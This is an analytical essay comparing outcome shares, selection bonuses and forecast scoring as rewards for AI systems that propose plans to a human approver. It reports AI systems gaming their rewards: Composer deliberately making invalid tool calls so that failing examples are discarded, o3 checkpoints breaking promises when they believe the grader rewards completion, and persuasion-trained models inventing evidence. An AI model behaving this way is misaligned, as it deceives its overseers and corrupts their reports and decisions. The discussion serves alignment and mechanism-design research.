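# Paying AI proposers a share of the outcome or scoring their forecasts: which scheme rewards persuading the approver

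## Why an AI that proposes plans may try to win approval

When people use AI systems for planning, the system often drafts a plan and a person or institution decides whether it goes ahead. If several AI systems draft rival plans, the arrangement resembles a company inviting bids for a contract, and it raises the same problem of how to reward bidders so that the best bid wins, rather than the best-argued one. The company can give bidders a share of whatever the winning plan brings in, or it can ask them to forecast how the plans would turn out and pay for accurate forecasts. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied such payments for decades, mostly with human experts in mind.

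Here, a proposer is an AI system that submits a plan and argues for it, and the approver is the person or institution that chooses a plan. There are several proposers, but only one plan goes ahead. The approver learns how that plan turned out but never learns how the others would have.

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, recommends building AI this way. He argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and then acts on them. In an "open agency", generative models produce many plans on request, independent critics help people compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen one in steps, with budgets and schedules. He has in mind jobs like building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler says explicitly that the same very capable model could fill any of these roles.

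The safety benefit comes from the handoffs between roles. A planner has to write its plan in a form that others can read, and selectors can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it. But selectors judge plans by their descriptions, and Drexler himself remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is sensible advice, but it also rewards planners for explaining their plans well.

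One reader of Drexler's essay calculated that even if people could read four billion proposals and pick one, their choice would convey only 32 bits of information about what they want, while a plan for an advanced task would be at least kilobytes long. Choosing between two plans conveys only one bit. Nearly everything else in the plan comes from the proposer, so the proposer's goals matter a good deal.

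### Two plans

In a simple example, plan A has a 50% chance of bringing in 200 and otherwise brings in nothing, for an average of 100. Plan B has an 80% chance of bringing in 120 and otherwise brings in nothing, for an average of 96. Everyone knows the payoffs, but only the proposers know the probabilities. An approver who wants the highest average should choose A.

A's expected value is only 4 higher than B's, so the proposer of B can reverse the choice with a small misstatement. It can convince the approver that B succeeds more than 83.3% of the time (100 divided by 120), or that A succeeds less than 48% of the time (96 divided by 200). Neither claim would seem suspicious. The result would also reveal little about the misstatement, because B, once chosen, succeeds four times out of five and A is never tried.

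### What counts as pay for an AI

For a language model, "pay" most directly means the reward in training, a number that the training process assigns to the model's behavior and uses to make highly scored behavior more common. More loosely, it means being kept and used, since developers retain the versions that do well and drop the rest. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, treats these as two different things for an AI to want. One AI might pursue high reward on the current training episode, while another might want influence once deployed and give up reward to get it.

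From here on, we assume that a proposer cares only about its pay, not about being loyal to the approver or telling the truth.

This is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and changed what the model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the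 task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model seems to have become more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training.

Højmark and colleagues treat this as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so a model that behaves this way on coding tasks may not do so in ordinary chat. A released model has also had the safety training that these checkpoints lacked. Still, assuming that the proposer cares only about its payment is a useful stress test, because a scheme that gives such a proposer no reason to mislead also gives a partly honest one no reason to.

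It can also hold as a description of behavior, with no claim about what the AI "wants". The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

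### The selection bonus and the selection gain

The simplest reward for a proposer is a selection bonus, a fixed amount it receives whenever the approver chooses its plan, whatever happens afterwards. Cursor has used something very close to this for its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit for the programmer to accept or reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives an illustrative reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model does best to make a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. (The reward in use is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size.) The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher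 rate.

That is a good result, and it shows when a selection bonus is harmless. A programmer can often tell at a glance whether the next line of code is the one she wanted, so acceptance is a reasonable measure of usefulness. The approver in the example can't see the probabilities, though, and a bonus of $b$ is worth the same to either proposer, whichever plan is better. If a clever presentation raises B's chance of approval from 30% to 70% and lowers A's by the same amount, then on average B's proposer earns an extra $0.4b$ and the approver loses $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$.

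To compare this scheme with others it helps to have one number. The selection gain is a proposer's expected pay if the approver chooses its plan, minus its expected pay if the approver doesn't, with the plan held fixed:

$$\text{selection gain} = E[\text{pay} \mid \text{chosen}] - E[\text{pay} \mid \text{not chosen}].$$

Holding the plan fixed matters because most schemes also reward a proposer for coming up with a better plan, which is what the approver wants. The selection gain excludes that reward and counts only what the proposer gains from the approver's decision. Under a selection bonus, it equals $b$ for every plan. Under a flat fee, it is zero, but then the proposer has no reason to work on its plan or its forecast either. Under a fixed share of the realized value, it depends on who receives the share.

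A proposer has an incentive to persuade when the selection gain is positive for a plan that is not the best one on offer. The definition deliberately excludes the best plan, A, because a proposer that gains from A's approval pushes the approver toward the choice she would make with full information. That proposer might still lie to get A approved, which would leave the approver worse informed for next time.

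### Persuading and informing

Informing someone means moving her belief toward what the speaker knows, while persuading her means moving it toward what the speaker wants her to believe. When B's proposer tells the approver that B works 80% of the time, it informs her but loses the contract.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measure persuasion as the listener's final belief in the claim the speaker favors minus her initial belief, whether or not the claim is true. They trained small language models on almost exactly that quantity, using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The model plays the prosecutor, and a larger model plays a juror who states a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a checker can spot what the prosecutor makes up. Against a stubborn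 juror who starts at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the smallest model's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86. Its invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also invented claims in two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues call this reward "outcome-only". The name can mislead, because the outcome is what the juror believes, regardless of whether the defendant committed the crime.

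Over 8,800 games, invented evidence and misrepresentation were among the strategies associated with the largest shifts in belief, but so were some respectable ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward didn't distinguish between the two kinds, so training could favor whichever came easiest, and the models turned to invention. Some of the invention looks more like error than lying, since later versions of the models were worse at recognizing false claims as false. A proposer trained on approval may therefore misinform the approver without intending to. The main limits of this evidence are that the juror was a language model and that the same model served as the checker. Penalizing dishonest strategies while telling the model which strategies were acceptable gave the best compromise, but persuasiveness still traded off against honesty.

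Competition among several persuaders more closely resembles the situation of rival proposers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned models to win over simulated audiences and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, made even small models significantly more persuasive through reinforcement learning, that is, by training on reward.

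In theory, competition between AIs can help the approver. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user, Alice, who consults several AIs built by designers with their own aims and then chooses an action. Under a condition weaker than perfect alignment, she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser in every Nash equilibrium, where no designer can gain by changing only its own AI's behavior. This seems harder to achieve when proposers earn a fixed bonus for being selected. The bonus is worth the same in every state of the world, so no combination of the proposers' aims depends on which plan is better.

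### Paying for accuracy

An approver can ask for something she is able to check. A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome, given that a particular plan goes ahead: "if you choose B, it succeeds with probability 80%." Let $q$ be the forecast, and let $o$ be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The quadratic score pays

$$1 - (q - o)^2.$$

A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the plan succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Now suppose that the forecaster believes the true probability is $p$. Its expected score is

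$$1 - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the forecaster's report, and it is zero when $q = p$. An honest forecast therefore gets the highest expected score, $1 - p(1-p)$, and a misreport lowers that score by the square of the difference between $q$ and $p$. An honest forecast scores 0.75 on average for A and 0.84 for B, because B is the more predictable plan. Claiming 95% for B would lower the expected score by 0.0225.

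A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert a flat $5 is also proper, since an honest report earns as much as any other. The useful rules are strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report maximizes the expected payment. For a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's quadratic score is $1 - 2(q-o)^2$. This is twice the score above, minus 1, so it gives the same incentives.

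For this guarantee, Chen and colleagues assume that experts are risk-neutral (they care only about the average payment) and don't mind which action the decision maker takes. A selection bonus breaks the second assumption. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this failure using the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster who gets a small kickback if it moves to a relative's banquet hall. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is just below the mayor's threshold can report a chance just above it and collect the kickback.

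In the two-plan example, B's proposer loses little by exaggerating. Assume for now that it is scored whether or not B is chosen, although a plan nobody carries out has no outcome to score. If it honestly reports 80%, its expected score is 0.84, but the approver chooses A. If it reports 85%, B appears to be worth 102 and wins, while the proposer's expected score falls by only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Any bonus above 0.0025 therefore makes the lie worthwhile.

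The approver can limit her loss from such lies by multiplying the score by a large number $K$. If B's true probability is $d$ below the 83.3% it needs to win, lying lowers the proposer's expected score by $Kd^2$, so it lies only when that is less than the bonus $b$. The lie loses the approver $120d$, so she never loses more than $120\sqrt{b/K}$. That limit is 12 when the score's scale is a hundred times the bonus, and 1.2 when it is ten thousand times. She can make the limit as small as she likes, but making it ten times smaller requires a scale a hundred times larger.

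Boutilier's neater remedy is to add a payment that offsets the kickback, so that the two together behave like a proper scoring rule. This works exactly only if the mayor knows what the forecaster stands to gain. With partial knowledge, she can only bound the misreporting. An approver who sets the bonus herself knows its size. But if the proposer is an AI of Redwood Research's second kind, which wants influence for its own sake, being selected is itself a bonus, and the approver has to guess its size, $b$.

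## The case for paying proposers a share of the outcome

The approver can also pay for results and let the proposer compare the plans. Chen et al. describe two ways to use an expert. A decision maker can collect forecasts and choose an action herself, in which case she has to reward accuracy. Or she can take a recommendation, in which case she has to make sure the expert profits most by recommending the action she would prefer.

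The second task can be very easy. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm remark that a decision maker who only wants to know the best action can promise the expert a lump sum if the action succeeds. If the sum is 10 and an action succeeds with probability $p$, the expert expects to earn $10p$, so it recommends the action most likely to succeed. The difficulties in their paper arise when the decision maker also wants honest forecasts.

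A lump sum for success works when every success is worth the same. In the running example, plan B succeeds more often but plan A brings in more on average, so a lump sum would make the expert recommend B. Paying the expert in proportion to what the plan brings in fixes this. With a 1% share, the expert expects 1.00 from A and 0.96 from B, so it recommends A without the approver having to check any of its arguments.

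### One adviser whose recommendation the approver follows

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which other payments would work as well as a share, and whether any of them could also reward accurate predictions. In their setting, a firm facing a major strategic decision hires an expert who knows more than it does. The firm will always choose the option that looks best according to the expert's report, so it can't promise to try others at random. It also can't base the expert's pay on what another option would have achieved.

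In the model, the approver has a finite list of plans, each with various possible outcomes. She assigns a value to every outcome and wants the highest value on average. A single adviser names a plan and gives a probability for each of its possible outcomes. The approver carries out the plan, observes the outcome and pays the adviser by a formula she announced beforehand. This formula, called the decision scoring rule, can depend only on the adviser's report and the observed outcome.

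An honest report names the plan that is best for the approver, given what the adviser believes, and states the adviser's true probabilities for that plan. A decision scoring rule $s$ is proper if an honest report earns at least as much on average as any other report, whatever the adviser believes. If $a^*$ is the best plan, $P_{a^*}$ the adviser's true forecast for it, and $\hat a$ and $\hat P$ any other recommendation and forecast, this means

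$$E[s(\hat P, o) \mid \hat a] \;\le\; E[s(P_{a^*}, o) \mid a^*].$$

An ordinary proper scoring rule satisfies a similar inequality, but both sides of that inequality average over the same event, such as tomorrow's weather. Here the two sides average over the results of different plans, because the adviser's report determines which plan is carried out. An adviser can therefore score well by predicting accurately or by choosing a plan whose result is easy to predict.

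A flat fee again counts as proper, so the paper adds a stricter standard. A rule is strictly proper with respect to the recommendation if an adviser who recommends an inferior plan always earns less than an honest one. A fixed share of any positive size meets this standard because the adviser's expected pay is that share of the plan's expected value. But the forecast doesn't affect the adviser's pay, so the approver has no particular reason to believe it.

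### An accurate forecast of the wrong plan

Paying an adviser by a standard accuracy score can lead it to recommend a bad plan, as a small example from Oesterheld and Conitzer shows. Suppose that the best plan has $n$ equally likely outcomes, while another plan is certain to lead to a single bad outcome. The approver pays by the Brier score, which is twice the probability that the adviser gave to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. An honest forecast earns $2 - 1 = 1$ for the certain plan and $2/n - 1/n = 1/n$ for the best plan, which is 0.1 when there are ten outcomes. The adviser therefore recommends the bad plan because an honest forecast of it earns more.

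The same thing happens with plans A and B, whose honest forecasts earn 0.75 and 0.84 under the quadratic score. The adviser recommends B, and if it could think of a plan that was sure to fail, it would recommend that instead and earn the maximum score of 1.

It helps to rewrite this score, using the fact that $o^2 = o$ when $o$ is 0 or 1:

$$1 - (q - o)^2 = 1 - q^2 + (2q - 1)\,o.$$

An adviser who forecasts $q$ receives $1 - q^2$ whatever happens, plus $2q - 1$ if the plan succeeds. When $q$ is below one half, the second amount is negative, so the adviser earns more if the plan fails. For example, a forecast of 30% earns 0.91 after a failure and 0.51 after a success.

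Othman and Sandholm's lump sum fixes this when there are only two outcomes. If the approver adds a payment of 1 for success to the quadratic score, the total becomes $1 + 2(qo - q^2/2)$. The adviser then gains from success whatever it forecasts, and an honest report earns $1 + p^2$ on average, which rises with the true probability $p$. The adviser therefore recommends the plan most likely to succeed and reports its true chance of success. This doesn't yet solve the problem for plans like A and B, because the approver still treats all successes as equally valuable.

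### Why only the average can be bought

Once plans can have more than two outcomes, the approver can no longer get a full forecast this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's first main result is that a proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended plan, but not about anything else in the forecast of its outcomes. An adviser that gets the average right and the probabilities wrong earns just as much, on average, as one that gets everything right. (The result assumes that the false forecast gives some probability to everything that might really happen, and that the average lies strictly between the best and worst possible values.)

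The first of the proof's two steps shows that, under a proper rule, an honest adviser must expect the same pay from any two plans with the same average value. Suppose that plans X and Y both average 100 and that the adviser expects more pay from X, perhaps because X is more predictable. If Y is improved slightly, to average 100.01, it becomes the better plan, but such a small improvement can't close the gap in the adviser's pay. The adviser still recommends X, so the rule isn't proper. This argument relies on Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that expected pay under a proper rule can't jump when the plan changes only slightly.

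The second step is about lying. Suppose the adviser knows that A brings in either 0 or 200 with equal probability, but reports a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 200. This false forecast is an even mixture of the true forecast for A and the forecast for a plan that brings in 100 for certain. All three forecasts average 100, so by the first step an honest report of any of them earns the same expected amount, $V$.

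If the false forecast were true, the adviser would expect to earn $V$ for reporting it. That $V$ is the average of what the report would be expected to earn if the plan behaved like the real A and what it would earn if the plan brought in 100 for certain. Neither amount can exceed $V$, because under a proper rule a false report never has a higher expected payment than an honest one, which earns $V$. Both must therefore equal $V$. So the false forecast also earns $V$ in expectation for the real A, and the adviser has misdescribed the risk without losing any expected pay.

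The adviser doesn't gain by misdescribing it either, so even a slight preference for honesty would lead the adviser to tell the truth. But the approver can't give the adviser an incentive to work out the risks, and if the adviser is an AI and the scheme sets its training reward, that reward does nothing to improve that part of its forecasts.

A similar argument restricts how pay can vary with the result. For any given report, the adviser must receive a fixed amount plus a fixed, non-negative fraction of the realized value. A cap breaks this rule. If the approver pays 1% of the value up to a cap of 120, the adviser expects 0.60 from A and 0.96 from B, and recommends B. Bonuses for very high results break the rule in the opposite direction, by favoring risky plans. With a bonus for any result over 150, the adviser would prefer a plan with a 10% chance of 200, and otherwise nothing, to plan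 B, which averages nearly five times as much.

Scoring forecasts is a problem only when the adviser's own recommendation affects what is being forecast. In the full version of the model, the approver learns something privately before she chooses, such as whether a competitor is about to enter the market. The adviser recommends a plan for each thing she might learn and estimates how likely each is. She can pay for these probabilities with an ordinary Brier score, on top of the adviser's share, because no recommendation can change what she is about to learn.

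### Selling shares at a rising price

A fixed share gives the adviser no reason to reveal even the average outcome it expects from the plan. The approver can learn this by selling the adviser shares at a price that rises with the number it buys. If the adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than it expects that share to pay, the approver can infer from the number bought how much the adviser thinks the plan is worth.

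Here is the simplest such rule, in units of 100, so that A is worth 1 on average and B is worth 0.96. One share pays the whole realized value $y$, and the adviser can buy fractions of a share. When it already holds an amount $q$, the price per share of buying slightly more is $q$. Buying $m$ shares therefore costs $m^2/2$ in total, and the adviser ends up with

$$s = m\,y - \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

An adviser who thinks that the plan is worth $\mu$ on average stops buying at $m = \mu$. So instead of trading, it can simply state $m$ as its estimate and let the approver apply the formula. Its expected pay is

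$$m\mu - \frac{m^2}{2} = \frac{\mu^2}{2} - \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2}.$$

The first term depends only on how good the plan is, and the second is a penalty for misstating it.

| Recommendation and claimed average | Pay if the plan succeeds | Pay if it fails | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, claimed at 1.00 (honest) | 1.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, claimed at 1.50 | 1.875 | −1.125 | 0.375 |
| B, claimed at 0.96 (honest) | 0.691 | −0.461 | 0.461 |
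| B, claimed at 1.05 | 0.709 | −0.551 | 0.457 |

The adviser earns the most on average by honestly recommending A. Exaggerating increases its pay when A succeeds, but the extra shares cost more than they are worth on average. The exaggerated claim for B costs the adviser very little, but unlike a forecaster with a selection bonus, it gains nothing from the claim.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's second main result is that, some edge cases aside, every proper decision scoring rule is equivalent to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project, on a price schedule that doesn't depend on which plan the adviser recommends. If the prices did depend on the plan, the adviser would look for the plan with the cheapest shares. The price can rise in many ways, and a fixed share is the special case in which the approver gives away some shares and offers no more for sale.

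A graph of an honest adviser's expected pay against the expected value of the plan it recommends shows why. Under the rule above, the curve is $\mu^2/2$. If the adviser claims a value of $m$, its expected pay lies on the tangent to the curve at $m$, and the slope of that tangent is the number of shares it holds. Because the curve bends upward, each tangent lies below it except where they touch, so a false claim earns less on average than a true one. The curve must also never slope downward, or the adviser would expect to earn more from a worse plan. The quadratic score fails this second condition. Its curve, $1 - p + p^2$, bends upward, as any useful accuracy score's must, but it falls until $p$ reaches one half.

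The table shows that an adviser can lose money. A human consultant might refuse such a contract, but the approver can add the same constant to every payment without changing the adviser's incentives. If no plan can be worth more than 2, adding 2 guarantees that an adviser who claims at most 2 never owes anything. An AI may not need the constant, because its reward can be negative, as it is when a programmer rejects one of Cursor's suggestions.

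### What the approver gains

The strongest reason to pay an adviser a share of the outcome is that it gives the adviser a motive to look for better plans. Suppose the adviser can investigate A and learn for certain whether it will succeed. Half the time it will, and the adviser recommends A, which brings in 200. Otherwise it recommends B, which brings in 96 on average. The approver's average rises from 100 to 148, and the value of a 1% share rises from 1.00 to 1.48, so the adviser investigates if the work costs it less than 0.48. An adviser paid the quadratic score for its recommended plan might investigate too, but if it learned that A would fail, it could still recommend A, forecast the failure and collect the full score.

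A 1% share still gives the adviser too weak a motive, because she gains only 0.48 from an investigation worth 48 to the approver. The approver could offer more, but she usually doesn't know what there is to find or how much effort finding it would take. For this situation, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, look for the payment scheme with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the ideal arrangement. The problem is probably less severe for an AI whose incentive is a training reward, because that reward doesn't come out of the project's revenue and the approver can make it as large as she likes.

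A large share also protects the approver from an adviser with other interests. If the adviser gains $b$ from seeing B chosen, and its share is $c$, it recommends B only when $b$ is more than $c$ times what she would lose. Her loss is therefore at most $b/c$, and doubling the share halves this limit. With the accuracy score in the previous section, she had to quadruple the scale to halve the limit.

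*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyzes payments to advisers whose reports may influence the evaluation that determines their pay. Larger payments can outweigh any limited interest the adviser has in the decision. But they don't help against an adviser that can influence its own evaluation, because they raise the reward for doing so by the same proportion. The realized value $y$ therefore has to come from a source the adviser can't affect.

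The share also removes the incentive to persuade, at least with one adviser. The adviser collects its share whichever plan the approver picks, so if she picks B rather than A, it loses 4 times $c$. The selection gain for B is negative. (When several proposers compete and only the winner receives a share, the calculation is different.)

The adviser may still lie to promote the better plan if the approver doesn't follow its advice automatically. Suppose she discounts its claims and is leaning toward B. Under the rising-price rule, an honest adviser would earn 0.461 from B, while claiming that A is worth 1.25 would earn 0.469 if the claim changed her mind. It would be willing to exaggerate A's value up to 1.28. The approver would end up with the better plan but a false idea of its value, which she may use in her next decision. Under a fixed share, exaggeration doesn't reduce the adviser's pay,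 so the approver can't rely on its numbers at all.

Finally, the approver has to evaluate only the outcome that occurred. She doesn't need to work out beforehand how much she would value every possible outcome, or occasionally carry out inferior plans to test their forecasts.

### What the approver gives up

She gives up most of the forecast. The adviser has reason to be careful when it tells her that A is the best plan and that A is worth 100 on average. It has no such reason to be careful about how likely A is to fail, how badly it might fail, or whether B was a close second. This is a problem for a firm that wants to know how much cash to keep in reserve in case A fails.

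A supporter of shares could reply that the firm should make the reserve part of the plan. The adviser would then choose between "A with a reserve of 50" and "A with a reserve of 80", and its share would give it a reason to choose well. That seems right for decisions the firm is happy to leave to the adviser. It doesn't help an approver who wants to understand the risks herself, or who wants a detailed forecast to judge afterwards how well the adviser understood the plan.

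The approver also pays for much besides the advice. With a 1% share, the adviser expects 1.00 for recommending A but would have expected 0.96 for recommending B, so only 0.04 of its pay depends on getting the choice right. The approver can take back much of the rest by charging a fixed fee for the share, but she has to set the fee without knowing how much the project would have brought in anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer show, for the case of several experts, that proper rules generally don't let her pay according to how much the advice changed her mind. The only alternative they see is to set each expert's stake, before hearing its information, by how useful she expects that information to be.

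The last problem is noise, which matters most when the adviser has to learn from its pay which plan is better. A's result is typically 100 away from its average and B's is 48 away, while A's average is only 4 higher. If a developer tried each plan $n$ times and compared the average results, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{(100^2 + 48^2)/n}$, which falls to 4 only after about 770 trials of each plan. Even then, B would come out ahead roughly one time in six. An AI that already understands the two plans and aims for the highest expected reward doesn't need these trials.

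## The case for scoring only the proposers' forecasts

An approver who wants to understand the risks and make the choice herself can ask the proposers for forecasts and pay them only for how accurate those forecasts turn out to be, instead of giving them a share of the result.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Policy Markets* (1996), described a betting version of this. To learn whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely, he suggested two sets of bets on war. The organizer would call off the first set if Clinton lost and the second if he won. The difference between the two prices would estimate how much the election affected the risk of war. Hanson's 1999 talk *Decision Markets* proposed the same method for questions such as the level of crime given gun control. In notes from a conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2014) describes an aid organization that runs such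 markets on rival projects to find the one with the greatest predicted impact.

In the running example, there would be one market for plan A and one for plan B. A contract on B pays 1 if B goes ahead and succeeds, and nothing if B goes ahead and fails. If the approver chooses A, the organizer cancels the market for B and buyers get their money back. Let $x$ be the price, $c$ the probability that she chooses B, and $p$ the probability that B succeeds if she does. A buyer's expected profit is

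$$c\,(p - x) + (1-c)\cdot 0.$$

This is positive whenever $x$ is below $p$, however unlikely B is to go ahead, so traders should buy until the price reaches $p$. The prices settle at 0.50 for A and 0.80 for B, so the approver calculates that A is worth 100 and B is worth 96, and she chooses A.

An approver can run the scheme with a few AI proposers instead of a crowd of traders. She asks each proposer to forecast how every plan would turn out if she carried it out, then pays each one the quadratic score of its forecast for the plan she chooses. Leaving the other forecasts unscored gives the proposers a reason to distort their reports, but the case for the scheme is easier to see if we first assume that they are honest.

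### Keeping the approver's values out of the payment

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) applies the scheme to a whole government, which Hanson calls futarchy. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a proposed policy becomes law when betting markets clearly estimate that it would raise that measure. In a shorter manifesto, *Futarchy*, he argues that a country shouldn't simply put its experts in charge because they might act in their own interest, and he expects similar problems if they become official advisers.

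Futarchy still needs a numerical measure of welfare, because its contracts pay in proportion to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers AI forecasters and removes this requirement. An accuracy score compares a forecast with what happened, so the approver doesn't have to write down how good each outcome would be. To score a forecast of plan B, she only needs to know whether B succeeded.

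Suppose plan A is a factory that would pollute a river. A proposer paid a share of the revenue has no reason to avoid or mention the pollution. The approver could subtract the damage from the value she shares, but then she has to put a price on the river and on anything else a capable proposer might sacrifice for revenue. Hudson considers specifying one's values a notoriously hard part of AI alignment. He adds that paying a share can fail if the outcome changes what the approver wants or her ability to report it honestly.

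With forecasts, the approver can ask how likely a plan is to pollute the river and decide afterwards how much that matters to her. But she has to think of asking. Hudson's model starts from a complete list of possible outcomes, while a real approver might leave the river off her list, and a proposer paid for forecasting revenue earns nothing by bringing it up. Scoring forecasts is still an improvement, because listing a plan's consequences seems easier than pricing them. It does give the approver more work, since she has to compare the forecasts for all the plans.

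### Forecasts that suit any preferences

Scoring also gives the approver a full forecast for each plan, which paying proposers a share of the outcome can't do. If she has to repay a loan of 100, for example, she might care only about the chance of bringing in at least that much. The same two forecasts then lead her to choose B, which repays the loan 80% of the time, over A, which does so 50% of the time. She can change her goal after reading the forecasts without having to change anyone's payment.

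Some reasonable preferences are beyond the reach of any payment for recommendations. Suppose she wants the highest average among plans with at most a 25% chance of bringing in nothing, and consider three plans besides A and B:

- Plan P brings in 90 for certain. She prefers B, which averages 96.
- Plan Q has a 50% chance of bringing in 300 and otherwise brings in nothing. She prefers B again, because Q fails too often.
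- Plan M turns out like P half the time and like Q half the time. It averages 120 and fails exactly 25% of the time, so she prefers M to B.

An adviser who honestly recommends M expects to earn the average of what that report would earn if the plan were really P and what it would earn if the plan were really Q. These amounts can't exceed what honest reports on P and Q would earn, respectively. Honest reports on P and Q, in turn, can't earn more than an honest report on B, or the adviser would sometimes recommend P or Q when B was available. The adviser therefore never earns more by recommending M than by recommending B. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an expert can profit most from recommending the approver's favorite plan only if a convex function of the probabilities can represent the approver's preferences, and this approver's preferences can't be represented that way.

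An approver with honest forecasts of B and M doesn't have this problem, because she applies her rule herself. Hudson requires only that she can rank any two forecasts and that her rankings are consistent.

### Claims that cost something

Hanson contrasts the price in a betting market with the "cheap talk" of media commentary. Traders lose money when they are wrong, while commentators lose nothing. Anyone who thinks the market price is a poor estimate can be told to "put up or shut up".

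A proposer with a fixed share is in the commentator's position, because its claims don't affect its pay. Under the quadratic score, B's proposer loses 0.01 on average by claiming a 90% chance of success instead of 80%, and 0.04 by claiming 100%.

Even when the approver sells shares at a rising price, the adviser is penalized for a false claim only if it misstates the average. The false forecast of A in the previous section misdescribed the risks, and the adviser lost nothing by making it. The Brier score penalizes that mistake, since an honest forecast of A earns 0.5 on average and the false one earns 0.125.

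Hanson's evidence that such incentives work comes mostly from ordinary betting markets. In his 2007 paper, he reports that betting markets came closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. This is good evidence that people forecast well when errors cost them money, but weaker evidence for decision markets, because nobody at Hewlett-Packard used the price to choose between plans, and every bet was settled.

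### What "if this plan is approved" means

A conditional forecast is supposed to give the approver an estimate of what a plan would do. But the payment settles only if she approves the plan, and her approval can be evidence about how the plan will turn out.

In Hanson's alternative to refunds, the organizer sells one contract that pays $1 if the approver chooses B and B succeeds, and another that pays $1 if she chooses B, whether or not it succeeds. If the contracts cost 24 and 30 cents, the ratio of the prices implies that B succeeds in 80% of the cases in which she approves it. If she approves B mainly in favorable cases, that figure will be higher than B's overall chance of success.

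Suppose B depends on a supplier whom the approver will meet before she decides. The supplier has a 75% chance of being reliable. B succeeds 96% of the time if the supplier is reliable and 32% of the time if not, so its overall chance of success is 80%. If she plans to approve B only after a good meeting, the honest forecast for B given approval is 96%, and a proposer who says 80% scores 0.0256 worse on average than one who says 96%. With the 96% forecast, B appears to be worth 115.2, while A is still worth 100.

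Nobody has lied, but the approver can easily misread the number. If she skips the meeting because of it and approves B at once, she gets 96 on average, less than she would get from A. If she keeps the meeting and chooses B after a good one and A after a bad one, she gets 111.4.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), argues that this undermines choosing by conditional markets. The markets estimate $P(\text{success} \mid \text{approved})$, while a decision requires $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{approve}))$, the chance of success if someone makes the approval happen. Dynomight's example is the chair of Tesla's board, Robyn Denholm, who is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would be slightly better. But if they have also heard rumors that Denholm wants to ruin Musk, they would take his firing as a sign that the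 rumors are true and that she may go on to damage the company. The price given that she fires him would then be low, even though firing him would help.

The forecast should include the effects of approving B, such as a competitor cutting its prices when it hears that B is going ahead. The supplier's reliability is different, because approval only reveals it.

An approver might promise to follow the forecasts so that her private knowledge plays no part. Dynomight replies that approval would still reveal what the other forecasters know. In one thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both, and the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, because if others discover that it always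 lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market for real and said he would reveal the type of coin B a day before the close. The price of B soon rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* in the site's newsletter. The price would be correct after the reveal, so the better coin would still be chosen. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version with no fixed closing time. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals the type of coin B.

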